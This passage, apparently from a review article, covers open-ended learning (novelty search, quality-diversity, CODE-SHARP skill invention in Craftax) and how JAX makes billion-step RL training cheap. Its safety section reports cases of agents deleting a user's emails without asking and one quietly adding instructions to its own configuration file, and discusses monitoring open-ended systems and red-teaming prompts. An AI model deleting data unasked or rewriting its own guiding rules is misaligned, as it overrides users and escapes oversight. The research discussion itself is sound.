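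A more serious weakness is that someone has to decide which differences in behaviour the summary should capture. A network's weights can vary in countless ways that make no interesting difference, and Clune notes that almost endlessly many weight settings make a walking robot fall over immediately. The choice is easy in the maze, because the goal and the summary are both places. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search kept its advantage with a larger summary, and that it also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those bred for walking. Still, nobody knows which summary of behaviour would lead to general intelligence, and Lehman and Stanley describe their own method as "not a panacea".

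Stanley and colleagues write that novelty searches also stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or places to go in a maze. A truly open-ended search would have to invent new problems along with new solutions. Clune adds that novelty alone leaves out the competition that makes each kind of animal good at what it does. He favours *quality-diversity* algorithms, which look for the best solution of every type, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. A solution developed for one type can replace the best solution of another if it does better there. In practice, people who distrust objectives have mostly ended up pursuing many at once. Go-Explore, the archive method that beat Montezuma's Revenge, is a quality-diversity algorithm.

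Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, lets visitors breed images by picking the ones they like. With no set target, the collection has branched into insects, animals and faces. Visitors reached one image, a skull, through earlier images that did not look like skulls. When an evolutionary algorithm tried to match the skull directly, it still had only poor likenesses after 30,000 generations.

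*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence (2026)* criticises novelty search because, without reusable basic parts, it gives no guarantee that a second run will find the same stepping stones or reach the same solution. The paper also considers an objection from the opposite side, the "Reward is Enough" hypothesis, which holds that maximising a complex reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. On that view, the maze experiment shows only that closeness to the goal was a bad reward, and a better one would have led the robots around the dead end.

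Lehman and Stanley reasonably reply that writing a better reward requires already knowing the route to the goal, and for ambitious goals nobody does. But their reply has limits, because splitting a goal into many partial ones and selecting on them separately can solve some deceptive problems without rewarding novelty.

### Does superhuman ability imply open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define superhuman intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They reason that people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes people must also be capable of it.

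The definition of superhuman intelligence does not by itself imply that such a system must be open-ended. A Go program that is no longer updated after training still beats every human, but it has stopped producing the series of ever-better policies that made it open-ended to expert players. A system could likewise be superhuman at a long list of tasks without improving further. It must be open-ended only if the list includes making discoveries without end, in which case the definition already includes novelty. Including this is reasonable, since most people would expect a superhuman intelligence to do science, but the claim then describes what we want from such a system more than what any such system must be like.

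Learnability is harder to derive, because being better than any human at many tasks does not imply that humans can follow the results. Hughes and colleagues themselves point out that if a system's products became too complex for people to understand, the system would no longer be open-ended to human observers. Such a system might well be superhuman, so the claim that every superhuman system is open-ended cannot hold for ordinary human observers unless one adds that the system must remain understandable. They add this elsewhere as one of the minimum specifications for a system worth building, and it is much easier to defend as a recommendation.

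*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a related argument by Genewein and colleagues that if intelligence is a kind of search, a suitable open-ended search becomes steadily more capable in general, and superintelligence amounts to super-creativity. Equating the two also settles part of the question by definition. *Beyond Fixed Representations* focuses more on what must happen inside a system for it to keep producing new things, and argues that the system must enlarge the set of representations it thinks with. An observer who only predicts outputs, as in the definition by Hughes and colleagues, would not see this enlargement directly.

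Besides the argument from definitions, Hughes and colleagues make a practical one against training on collected data alone. They concede that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, since any superhuman system will have learned from some body of data, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently beforehand. It would have to show how discoveries are made, and people seldom record that process neatly. They recommend building a dataset as scientists do, by proposing hypotheses, testing them and keeping the results.

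On this basis they predicted in 2024 that making models larger and training them on passively collected data would soon stop yielding gains. Models have become far stronger since then, and some now produce new mathematical results. But developers have also added reinforcement learning and tools that let a model check its own work, so this progress is not a clean test of the prediction. It loosely fits the recommendation, because these additions give models experience that no fixed collection of text contains.

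### Small worlds as stand-ins

The remaining claim matters most for benchmarks. Stanley and colleagues describe their field's artificial worlds, in which simulated creatures chase, eat and outgrow one another, as of little interest in themselves but useful for studying the larger question of what sets off an explosion of complexity.

The history of those worlds is a reason for caution, because a small world can satisfy a measure of open-endedness without showing much of what the measure was meant to capture. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced activity statistics, a set of measurements of how open-ended such a world is. A world named Geb later met the test's highest standard. According to Stanley and colleagues, though, anyone watching could see that Geb was still very far from nature. Some creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else happened.

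Jiang and colleagues support open-endedness research but object to the usual test worlds. They call a simulator *static* if its sources of variation stay the same throughout training, and they count both Atari and NetHack as static, even though NetHack's dungeons differ in every game. A static simulator offers only the experiences its designers made possible, however many levels it has. Their argument implies that no agent trained only in NetHack or Crafter can become general.

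Their framework also contains the best defence of bounded worlds. An outer loop keeps looking for new data or simulators, and an inner loop trains the agent on what the outer loop has found so far. The world is static within the inner loop, so a bounded game can test whether an agent explores well, remembers what it has seen and builds new skills on old ones. The larger system would need all of these abilities, but a bounded game cannot test whether a system can extend its own world. Clune also argues for starting small, because a generator able to produce every possible environment might have too much to search through, and a narrower world with familiar physics would teach skills more relevant to our own world.

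#### The problem of the fixed reward list

Crafter and its successors reward an agent for reaching listed achievements. These look like targets chosen in advance, which novelty search was meant to avoid.

The resemblance is only partial. In the maze, the score measured distance to one far-off goal. An achievement list rewards the steps on the way, such as making the wooden pickaxe before the stone one, so the reward rarely leads the agent away from the diamond. But this works only because the game's designer already knew the route and had found the stepping stones for the agent, which was supposed to be the hard part. Lehman and Stanley criticised carefully graded lessons in evolutionary computation for the same reason, since they require close knowledge of the problem, which nobody has when the goal is ambitious.

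A cleaner design hides the list from the agent and uses it only for scoring. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) takes this approach. A language model reads the game's source code and writes small programs, each of which defines a skill, gives a reward when the agent achieves it, and names the skills to use if something is missing. If the target is a stone pickaxe and the agent has no stone, the program redirects it to the skill for mining stone. A new skill enters the collection only if the language model judges it correct, feasible and different from the existing ones, and the agent's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points in a trial. These checks are close to practical versions of novelty and learnability. PPO then trains a network using only these rewards.

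In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, the team removed every mention of the 22 achievements from the language model's input. After 100 million environment steps, the agent's success rate averaged 67.2% across the achievements. Two earlier methods in which language models also propose goals averaged about 39% and 40%. The agent crafted iron tools in more than 94% of episodes and found a diamond in 16%.

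The more informative experiment used the full Craftax, which adds NetHack-style dungeon floors. Bornemann and colleagues trained their system for two billion steps, which took about three days, and it collected about 90 skills. They then tested the agent on four tasks with up to 11 parts each, again using a geometric-mean score. A language model wrote a plan in code specifying which skills the agent should use.

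| Agent | Average score on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Trained only on skills the system invented | 50.5 |
| Trained on the game's reward list, then fine-tuned on each task | 47.9 |
| Trained only on the tasks themselves | 12.2 |
| Language model choosing every action | 6.7 |

Training directly on the hard tasks worked badly, as expected from the argument about deception. Training on the reward list worked about as well as training on invented skills, so the list did not mislead the agent much here. Training on the list did better on the two tasks that require going deeper into the dungeon, probably because the game rewards this, while training on invented skills did better at crafting and fighting.

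These results come with qualifications. Every agent had a minimum health level so that it would not die early, which makes the game easier. The agent with invented skills also had the planner's help, but the planner cannot explain the whole result, since the same arrangement with skills as fixed lists of steps scored only 14.1. The experimenters also wrote the four tasks, so the comparison still needed a human list even though the agent learned without one.

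#### The problem of borrowed knowledge

The other objection is that language models already contain a good deal of information about games like Minecraft and NetHack. If a system built on such a model learns to make an iron pickaxe, it may be reproducing what people discovered, in which case its success in the small world is little evidence that it can make discoveries itself.

Hughes and colleagues see this knowledge as what older open-ended searches lacked. Those searches had trouble telling interesting novelty from dull novelty, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned something about what people find interesting. Human inventors also start from what others already know. On this view, an agent that begins with no knowledge is an unrealistic stand-in for the systems people will build.

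The experiments by Bornemann and colleagues partly separate the two sources of success. In XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid puzzles, the rules for combining objects change at random between episodes, so knowing how to craft things in Minecraft is not enough. The invented skills still had a median success rate of 79.2%, compared with 29.7% for the better of the earlier methods. But the language model had access to the source code, which showed how the rules worked. In a simulated kitchen, it was given only the starting state, and the median was 66.7% over 98 tasks. Their further tests showed that when the model gets little information about the environment, performance depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

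The low score of the language model that chose every action shows that knowledge of a game does not automatically become skill at playing it. This result comes from one way of prompting one model, so it does not establish a limit on language models in general. A single ranking of agents with and without language models has no clear meaning, because agents trained from scratch show what a learning algorithm can discover from reward and experience, while agents that include a language model show what a system can do with human knowledge and some experience.

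### Systems that are unpredictable by design

Pursuing open-endedness means building systems whose later products their makers cannot foresee. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that this unpredictability makes such systems a separate safety problem. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues, whose novelty condition requires that a system's products keep becoming harder to predict. A safety check carried out today therefore becomes less and less informative about later products.

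They express this as a claim about probability, that the observer assigns a lower average probability to some later product. Strictly, this does not follow from the error condition, even with the usual logarithmic error. Suppose one forecast always gives the real outcome a probability of 0.5, while another gives it 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. The second has a larger average error (0.93 against 0.69) but also a larger average probability (0.89 against 0.5). The main worry does not depend on this step, because larger error is bad enough. A more important problem is that the novelty condition does not specify how fast predictability must fall, so a system can formally count as open-ended and be hardly less predictable next year than now.

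Unpredictable products need not be harmful, either. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future product as its expected harm, given what the observer knows at time $t$, and say that certification fails if one product stays under an acceptable threshold while a later one exceeds it. Their formula bases both estimates on what the observer knows at time $t$, so the observer can already see that the later product is too risky. They describe a more worrying case in words, where today's estimate is low but wrong. Novelty and learnability do not imply that this will happen. On whether later products will still match human values, they acknowledge that their condition needs an extra assumption about values.

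Learnability helps somewhat here, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. This supports Sheth and colleagues' recommendation to oversee a system continuously rather than test it once before release. They suggest screening every product with monitors that need little compute and passing doubtful ones to more capable reviewers, limiting how much each product may differ from the last, and keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Any such limit reduces novelty to some degree. They call the conflict a trilemma, in which a system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once. They do not derive it, and a better monitor could presumably make a system safer at the same speed.

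Their real-world cases come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people let act on their accounts and files. One agent began deleting its user's emails after it ran short of working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The first case is a memory failure in an agent with an ordinary task, and has little to do with open-endedness. The second is more relevant, because the agent altered the rules meant to guide it.

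A few proponents want open-ended systems to be able to change their own goals. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension (2026)* includes this ability in its definition of open-ended intelligence and argues that a system with fixed values cannot stay open-ended. If that were right, nobody could make an open-ended system safe by giving it good permanent values. But AlphaGo is open-ended under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, because its successive policies were new and instructive to expert players, even though its goal was always to win at Go. Open-endedness therefore does not require changing goals, though it is unknown whether a system with broad abilities could also keep a fixed one.

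One of the two main arguments for optimism about safety comes from Stanley and colleagues, who suggest that it may be easier to design a world in which gentle cooperation flourishes than to write human values down as mathematics, since an open-ended process produced those values in the first place. Evolution is an awkward precedent because, as Sheth and colleagues point out, it selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that care about other things, such as sugar. A designer who selects for cooperation could likewise get agents that want something else that happened to go along with it.

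The other argument is that open-ended search is useful for finding faults. Samvelyan used an evolutionary search method, Rainbow Teaming, to produce a wide variety of prompts that make language models misbehave, and reports that it helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that the risks of the search itself still need to be studied.

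Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems, but they also devote a section of their paper to the dangers, including the possibility that nobody can steer such a system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness. They call this an unsolved problem. It could also make the system less useful, because an undirected system that explores all of mathematics could spend its time on theorems nobody cares about.

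An agent in Craftax can surprise its developers only with moves the game allows, and Sheth and colleagues agree that games can tolerate freer exploration than drug discovery or robotics. They also call for safety benchmarks whose tasks and criteria change as the system under test changes. A game with fixed rules and rewards does not provide that, though it would be an inexpensive place to try out monitors before anyone relies on them elsewhere.

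## How JAX makes billion-step experiments affordable

Small worlds can stand in for larger ones only if researchers can run long experiments in them. A billion environment steps of Crafter take a week on a desktop machine. On the same machine, Craftax-Classic, a remake by Matthews and colleagues, takes about 41 minutes, and the larger Craftax takes about an hour. Both are faster mainly because the game runs on the graphics card (GPU), alongside the neural network that plays it. Most researchers who run environments on the GPU use JAX, a Python library from Google for computing with large arrays.

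### Simulating on one chip, learning on another

Before JAX environments, the game usually ran on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU. At every step, several CPU processes each advanced a few copies of the game. The training program gathered the observations and copied them to the GPU, where the network chose an action for each game. The program then copied the actions back to the CPU. After several rounds, the network learned from the collected experience, and in the simplest version the games paused during learning.

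Each chip therefore spends much of its time waiting for the other. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) put the simulator's share of training time at 50–90%, which limits how much a faster simulator alone can speed up training. If simulation takes 90% of the time, eliminating it would make training ten times faster. If it takes 50%, training would only double in speed. Speeding up training more than a hundredfold also requires faster learning and less copying.

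Rewriting the game in a fast language such as C++ shortens the CPU's part of the work, but the data still has to travel repeatedly between the CPU and GPU, as Ponse, Plaat and Moerland (2026) point out in *Jaxnasium*. This can slow training a lot even in CartPole, a simple game in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and each step takes a few lines of arithmetic. In *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, Farr (2026) trained the same PPO code on two versions of CartPole. With 16 copies of the game on the CPU, one GPU choosing actions and another learning, training ran at about 21,300 steps per second. With 64 copies inside a compiled JAX program, a single GPU reached 590,000. The extra copies explain some of the gap, but CartPole needs so little computation that the slower system probably spent most of its time copying data and coordinating.

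### A game written as a function

JAX can only compile *pure* functions, whose results depend on nothing but their inputs and which change nothing else. An ordinary game breaks this rule, because it keeps the world in memory and alters it with every move. In JAX, the programmer passes the whole world in and gets a whole new world back:

```
observation, new_state, reward, done = step(key, state, action)
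```

Here `state` holds everything about the world, such as the map, the creatures' health and the player's inventory, and `done` marks the end of an episode. The `key` supplies the randomness. JAX has no hidden source of random numbers, so the program starts from one key and splits it into fresh ones. The same key, state and action lead to the same next state, although repeating an entire experiment exactly is harder.

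The first influential environment of this kind was Brax, released by Google researchers in 2021. Brax simulates rigid bodies such as robots and, as *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) explains, runs the simulation and the training on the same device. Matthews and colleagues credit it with starting the wave of JAX environments, because it showed that training with very many copies of a simulation could cut waiting time without much harm to the results. Robert Lange's Gymnax (2022) did the same for small classic test problems. Craftax and many later environments follow its simple interface of two functions, `reset` and `step`.

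Having the whole state in one object has benefits besides speed. An algorithm for unsupervised environment design can save a level, edit it and start an agent in it, with no special support from the game. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a set of Atari games in JAX. A researcher can change any value in these games between two steps, for instance to test whether an agent relies on an enemy always standing in the same place.

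Once the game is a pure function, JAX's `jit` transformation can pass it to the XLA compiler, which produces code for a GPU or a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. Because XLA compiles the whole computation at once, it can merge many small operations into fewer large ones.

The programmer writes the rules for one player in one world, and the `vmap` transformation turns them into a function that runs thousands of worlds at once. It adds a dimension to every array, so that a single array operation moves all the zombies in 1,024 worlds. The result is called a *vectorised environment*. It suits GPUs, which are good at applying the same arithmetic to many numbers. On the Craftax project page, the developers name this parallelism as the main reason for the game's speed.

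Finally, `scan` runs the loop inside the compiled program and passes the result of each step to the next. An ordinary loop would return to Python after every step, and Python is slow.

### Playing and learning in one program

Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues (2021), in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning*, combined these tools at DeepMind. In their design, Anakin, the game, the choice of actions and the learning all belong to one compiled program. The CPU starts the program and then has almost nothing to do. A simplified version for PPO looks like this:

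```
def play_one_step(carry, _):
    params, worlds, obs, key = carry
    key, k_act, k_env = split(key, 3)
    action = sample(policy(params, obs), k_act)
    keys = split(k_env, 1024)                    # one key per world
    next_obs, worlds, reward, done = vmap(step)(keys, worlds, action)
    return (params, worlds, next_obs, key), (obs, action, reward, done)

def one_update(carry, _):
    carry, batch = scan(play_one_step, carry, length=64)
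    params, worlds, obs, key = carry
    params = ppo_update(params, batch, obs)      # learn from 64 x 1,024 steps
    return (params, worlds, obs, key), None

train = jit(lambda carry: scan(one_update, carry, length=15_258))
```

The inner `scan` plays 64 steps in all 1,024 worlds. The outer `scan` alternates between playing and learning until the interaction budget runs out. All observations stay on the GPU, and the code reads much like the textbook description of reinforcement learning. Older large-scale systems had to run acting and learning in separate programs.

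Another JAX transformation, `pmap`, copies the program onto several chips, which average their updates to the network. Hessel and colleagues found that speed grew almost in proportion to the number of TPU cores, up to the 128 they tested. With small networks and grid worlds, Anakin reached 5 million steps per second on an eight-core TPU that Google then offered for free. The DeepMind group also used Anakin to search for a new learning rule across 60,000 environments at once. The search ran at more than 3 million steps per second for about 24 hours and cost roughly 100 dollars, or about 40 cents per billion steps.

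Anakin works only if the game itself is written in JAX. For other games, Hessel and colleagues proposed a second design, Sebulba, which runs the games on the CPU and splits the TPU cores between acting and learning. Sebulba trained an agent on 200 million frames of an Atari game in about an hour, for $2.88.

PureJaxRL, which Chris Lu and colleagues released in 2022, made the single-program idea popular with small laboratories by fitting PPO for one GPU into a short, readable file. According to the project's own description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it trained one agent ten times faster than a well-known PyTorch implementation. Because the whole training run is a pure function, `vmap` works on that too, and PureJaxRL could train 2,048 agents at once in half the time the PyTorch code needed for one. The often-quoted 4,000-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. It applies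 to training thousands of separate agents on very simple games, which is useful for trying out settings or running many seeds, but a researcher training a single agent gets only the tenfold speed-up.

### A billion steps in an hour

Running one billion steps in an hour requires about 278,000 steps per second. For their billion-step experiments, Matthews and colleagues used the settings in the code above, 1,024 worlds and 64 steps, which give 65,536 transitions per PPO update and about 15,300 updates in the whole run. Each update goes through the data four times in eight minibatches of 8,192 transitions and adjusts the network after each minibatch, which makes 32 adjustments per update and about 488,000 in total. To finish within the hour, the GPU has to simulate 65,536 steps of the game and make 32 adjustments to the network every 0.24 seconds.

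Matthews and colleagues measured their best speeds with 4,096 worlds on a desktop machine's RTX 4090 graphics card. Craftax-Classic ran at 405,618 steps per second and Craftax at 266,961, compared with 1,580 for the original Crafter on the same machine. These are the 257-fold and 169-fold gains quoted for the two games. The measurements include the time spent learning, so they are closer to what a researcher would experience than most such numbers.

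These speedups partly reflect differences other than JAX. Crafter gives its agent images, while both Craftax versions in the test used symbolic observations. Matthews and colleagues report that their symbolic version runs about ten times faster than their pixel version. By that estimate, the gain for Craftax-Classic would be closer to 25-fold if both games used images. The learning code also differed, since Crafter ran with a standard PyTorch library and Craftax with a pipeline based on PureJaxRL. However, the 169-fold figure also understates the gain, because Craftax is a much bigger game than Crafter.

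Even a 25-fold speedup changes which experiments are possible. In symbolic Craftax, ten runs of a billion steps each take about ten hours together on one desktop GPU.

### What the speed costs

JAX's compiler needs the size of every array in advance, so a JAX game cannot let the number of creatures grow freely. Craftax-Classic allows at most three zombies, three cows, two skeletons, three arrows and ten growing plants at a time. The program always simulates the maximum number and discards the effects of creatures that do not exist. Matthews and colleagues say that the original Crafter rarely shows more than these numbers at once, so the remake plays nearly the same. A game with large crowds would waste much more computation or need different rules.

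Branches are a related problem. An ordinary program runs only one side of an `if`. When `vmap` runs thousands of worlds through the same instructions, some worlds need one side and some the other, so JAX computes both sides for every world and then picks the right result for each. This hardly matters for small branches. Karten and colleagues' JAX version of a Pokémon battle simulator selects among 1,370 move effects, and it still reached 500 million steps per second with randomly chosen moves.

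#### Starting new worlds

In Craftax, the branch that starts a new episode takes the most computation. Generating a world's nine floors requires running several passes of a noise algorithm and placing rooms. If JAX computes both sides of every branch, it generates a new world for every copy of the game at every step, whether or not that copy's episode has just ended. Episodes typically last hundreds of steps, so the program discards more than 99% of these worlds.

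Matthews and colleagues avoid most of this with what they call *optimistic resets*. At each step the program generates only one new world for every 16 copies of the game, or 64 worlds for 1,024 copies. Each copy whose episode has just ended takes a different one of these worlds. If more than 64 episodes end in the same step, some copies share a world. With episodes of 200 steps, about five end per step on average, and they put the chance of more than 64 below one in ten billion. Optimistic resets made Craftax about twice as fast.

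That estimate assumes that episodes end independently. In a game with a short time limit, thousands of copies that start together could also run out of time together, and many would then get the same level. Craftax allows 100,000 steps per episode, and its agents nearly always die long before that, at different times.

Farr tested optimistic resets in other games. On Kinetix, a physics game with randomly generated levels, training with 16,384 copies ran at 4,900 steps per second when every copy generated a new level at every step. That is slower than NetHack in Matthews and colleagues' test, although NetHack runs on the CPU. With one new level for every 64 copies, the speed rose to about 105,000 steps per second, and the time for a billion steps fell from more than two days to under three hours. In very simple games such as CartPole, with only 1,024 copies, optimistic resets made training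 slower because an ordinary reset takes almost no time. On a simplified Breakout, agents trained with optimistic resets finished with an average score of 52.5, compared with 64.9 for the usual method. The difference was not statistically significant over ten training seeds, though such a noisy test could miss a modest loss.

#### Compiling, memory and images

Compilation takes time. According to CoGrid's *JAX Backend*, the manual for a library of grid worlds, the first call to a game's step function starts the compiler, and later calls run orders of magnitude faster. Changing the number of worlds changes the array sizes, which requires compiling again. The delay matters little over a billion steps, but a million-step run in Craftax takes only about four seconds at full speed, so compiling can easily take longer than the experiment.

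GPU memory limits how many worlds can run together. One Craftax observation contains 8,268 numbers, so storing 65,536 observations as 32-bit values takes about 2.2 gigabytes, before counting the worlds themselves, the network and the working space for learning. PPO code often makes a second, shuffled copy of the whole batch. Farr's library, BOONTA, saves that memory by shuffling a list of positions in the batch instead.

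Images make the problem worse. A Craftax image has 110 by 130 pixels in three colours, or 42,900 numbers, so the same batch would fill 11 gigabytes, nearly half of an RTX 4090. The GPU also has to draw every image. In JAXtari, about four times as many copies of a game fit on one card when agents receive a list of objects instead of an image. Training for 100 million steps took less than 17 minutes with objects and just under an hour with images. JAX benchmarks are therefore fast partly because they leave vision out of the test. Matthews and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that images add a separate problem, learning to see, to a benchmark meant for exploration and memory.

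#### More worlds, fewer updates

Running more copies of an environment in parallel raises the number of steps per second but can hurt learning, because each batch also grows and the same interaction budget contains fewer updates. In Farr's speed tests on CartPole, the JAX library Stoix went from 0.66 million steps per second with 64 copies to 27 million with 65,536, while the average final score fell from 496 to 141 out of a possible 500. With 65,536 copies and 128 steps each, one update used 8.4 million steps.

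Craftax-Classic was less sensitive to the number of copies. Running 16,384 copies instead of 1,024 only roughly doubled Stoix's speed, from 170,000 to 330,000 steps per second, which shows that the GPU was already close to its limit. The average score fell from 11.6 to 9.8. Researchers can compensate by running fewer steps between updates. In another of Farr's experiments, 32,768 copies played only 16 steps at a time, and the agents averaged about 17 points after almost a billion steps.

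### Fast simulators without JAX

JAX is one of several ways to get a fast simulator. EnvPool runs games written in C++ on the CPU and advances many copies in parallel threads. On a very large CPU machine, with 128 cores across two server processors, Delfosse and colleagues measured at most 280,000 Atari steps per second for EnvPool and 360,000 for a similar, newer system. JAXtari ran at a million or more on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The games are not exactly the same, because JAXtari rewrites each one by hand and aims for similar difficulty and learning curves, whereas EnvPool runs the original Atari software.

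EnvPool now also has a C++ version of Craftax that runs without JAX. Its documentation describes tests that run whole games in both versions and compare every state, reward and observation. The only differences are rounding errors in the last digits of some pixel values. The random numbers also match, so a world seed produces the same world in both versions. A laboratory with many CPU cores and an existing PyTorch system can therefore train on Craftax without rewriting anything.

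PufferLib, an open-source library, goes further with games written in plain C. Most of them are small, and each runs at more than a million steps per second on one CPU core. PufferLib's developers calculate that a billion steps would still take about 15 minutes to simulate, but the network waits for only about ten seconds because the CPU advances one group of games while the GPU chooses actions for another. They report training at up to 4 million steps per second on an RTX 5090. That speed requires tiny networks of about 150,000 weights. Networks with 2 to 3 million weights train at 500,000 to a million steps per second.

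PufferLib shows that copying data between chips need not be a bottleneck if the program does other work at the same time. PufferLib lacks some of JAX's conveniences, since each game needs its own C code and researchers can't use `vmap` to run whole experiments in parallel.

Other projects run the game on the GPU without JAX. WarpDrive did so with code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs, but Ponse and colleagues say that the effort of writing CUDA put many researchers off. Madrona is an engine that simulates many worlds together on the GPU, so Ponse and colleagues do not describe it well when they list it among the fast simulators that still have to send data back and forth between the CPU and GPU. According to the *playground technical report*, MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robots, uses Madrona's renderer to draw images for many robots at once, so that training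 from camera images also stays on a single GPU.

#### Craftax in CUDA

The clearest challenge to JAX's speed comes from ports of Craftax, which was written in JAX. *craftax.cu autocuda results* (brycelelbach, 2026), a table of measurements on GitHub, compares the JAX version with one in CUDA. On the same RTX 3090, an older consumer card, and with the same training settings, the JAX version trained at 107,000 steps per second and the CUDA version at 796,000, about 7.4 times faster. Even without learning, the JAX version ran at only about 300,000 steps per second with 4,096 worlds, and it ran out of memory with 32,000. A further optimised CUDA version reached 3 million steps per second, which the table lists as a 28-fold gain, but that run used a much more powerful card.

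Karten and colleagues found the opposite for Pong. On an RTX 5090, PPO training ran 42 times faster with a JAX version of the game than with PufferLib's C version, reaching 35.5 million steps per second. This is plausibly because Pong has a tiny state and few branches, so JAX wastes little computation, while Craftax has many kinds of creatures, many special cases and slow resets. The training code also differed, so the factor of 42 does not measure the difference between the game versions alone.

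#### Letting an agent do the rewriting

Until recently, the main objection to these rewrites was the labour, since a port could take an expert months. Karten and colleagues gave the job to a coding agent running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The agent translated each game piece by piece, and tests compared the translation with the original, first for individual pieces, then for how they worked together, then for whole episodes. As a last check, the researchers trained RL agents in one version and scored them in the other. The coding agent wrote every line of the five environments, including a JAX rewrite of a Pokémon simulator with more than 100,000 lines of TypeScript. The simulator went from 681 training steps per second to 15 million. A Game Boy emulator, translated into Rust for the CPU, sped up by a factor of only 1.5, because an emulator has to follow the original hardware cycle by cycle.

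The tests matter more than the translation. The agent failed to translate a simulated running robot in 42 attempts when it could compare only whole episodes, because an error in one force made everything afterwards wrong. With tests for each part, it succeeded in five attempts. The new version still matched the original less closely than in the other games. Robots trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original, a gap slightly above the 100-point limit that Karten and colleagues had set for calling two versions equivalent.

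### Why speed figures are hard to compare

The table collects training speeds for Craftax and Craftax-Classic. The last column comes from dividing a billion steps by the speed.

| Game and software | GPU | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic, JAX (Matthews and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 406,000 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax-Classic, Stoix with default settings (Farr) | A100 | 330,000 | 51 minutes |
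| Craftax-Classic, BOONTA with all optimisations (Farr) | A100 | 790,000 | 21 minutes |
| Craftax, JAX (Matthews and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 267,000 | 1 hour |
| Craftax, JAX (brycelelbach) | RTX 3090 | 107,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Craftax, CUDA (brycelelbach) | RTX 3090 | 796,000 | 21 minutes |
| Craftax, optimised CUDA (brycelelbach) | RTX Pro 6000 | 3,010,000 | 5.5 minutes |

Speeds can be compared fairly only between rows with the same game, GPU and source. Matthews and colleagues' speeds are best cases, measured with whichever number of worlds ran fastest. Their own billion-step run on Craftax-Classic took 51 minutes, not 41. Farr ran all the libraries with the same number of worlds and the same networks, but part of BOONTA's speed comes from doing some arithmetic at lower precision.

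Many published speed figures come from running the game with random actions and no learning. In Karten and colleagues' tests, their fast Pokémon simulator ran 33 times slower during PPO training than with random actions. Both they and Ponse and colleagues also leave out compile time, which is reasonable for predicting the duration of long runs but gives a poor estimate for short ones.

The amount of training computation per step also varies. In Farr's longest Craftax-Classic run, 996 million steps took an estimated 16 minutes on one A100 and 4.6 minutes on eight. PPO went through each batch twice in that run, compared with four times in Matthews and colleagues' setup, so the GPU did less work per step. Farr also reports how long the agents took to first average 10 points in training, a measure that is more useful to researchers but rarely published. This took 205 seconds on one GPU and 72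 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs processed steps 3.7 times as fast as one, but the agents reached that score only 2.8 times as fast.

### JAX in late 2026

By 2026 speed was no longer the main difficulty with JAX environments. Ponse and colleagues report that each collection of games has its own interface, and that programmers rewrite the same algorithm for each kind of observation and action. Their library, Jaxnasium, wraps more than 300 existing environments, including Craftax, so that one PPO implementation can train on nearly all of them. The same compiled program can also run CPU games through a *callback*, in which it pauses, gets the next step from the CPU and continues. In tests on one RTX 5090, this was at least as fast as software designed for CPU games. The main comparison used six simple games with very small networks, and Ponse and colleagues did not test several GPUs, where a separate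 design like Sebulba might do better.

Farr's library has the same goal but focuses on the hardware. The same algorithm can run on one GPU or eight, whether or not the games are written in JAX. On the simplified Breakout, the single-program design reached 3.72 million steps per second on one GPU, while the design with separate acting and learning reached 3.53 million on two, so splitting the work gained nothing for a game that already runs in JAX.

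The benefit of a fast simulator also depends on the size of the network. In Matthews and colleagues' Craftax experiments, each network had roughly 5 million weights, and simulation and learning each took a noticeable share of the time. Karten and colleagues repeated their timings with networks of 200 million weights. At that size, simulation took at most 4% of training time in all their single-agent games, so doubling its speed would have shortened training by at most 2%.

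## Craftax: its rules, scoring and first results

Once a billion steps took less than an hour, researchers could test how much of Crafter's difficulty came from the game and how much from its limit of one million steps. Matthews and colleagues ran this test for the paper that introduced Craftax (ICML 2024), and the result convinced them that the field needed a harder game.

### Crafter without the step limit

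Craftax-Classic keeps Crafter's 22 achievements and 17 actions. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO on it for a billion steps, a thousand times Crafter's step budget. The run took 51 minutes, and the agent averaged about 90% of the maximum return, or roughly 20 points out of 22. In Hafner's original Crafter tests, human experts averaged 14.3 points and a PPO agent averaged 4.2.

The detailed curves for this experiment show PPO with memory, averaged over ten training seeds. The agents reliably unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements and collected diamonds fairly often, but almost never ate a plant they had grown. Matthews and colleagues thought the game was so close to solved that releasing Craftax-Classic alone would be of little use.

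The comparison with Hafner's agents does not isolate the effect of the step limit, because those agents learned from images and the new ones from symbolic observations. A rough check suggests that most of Crafter's difficulty for PPO probably came from the limit. PPO agents trained for only a million steps with symbolic observations in the surface world of the full Craftax, which is essentially Crafter's, averaged about 5 points, close to Hafner's 4.2.

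### What happens in an episode

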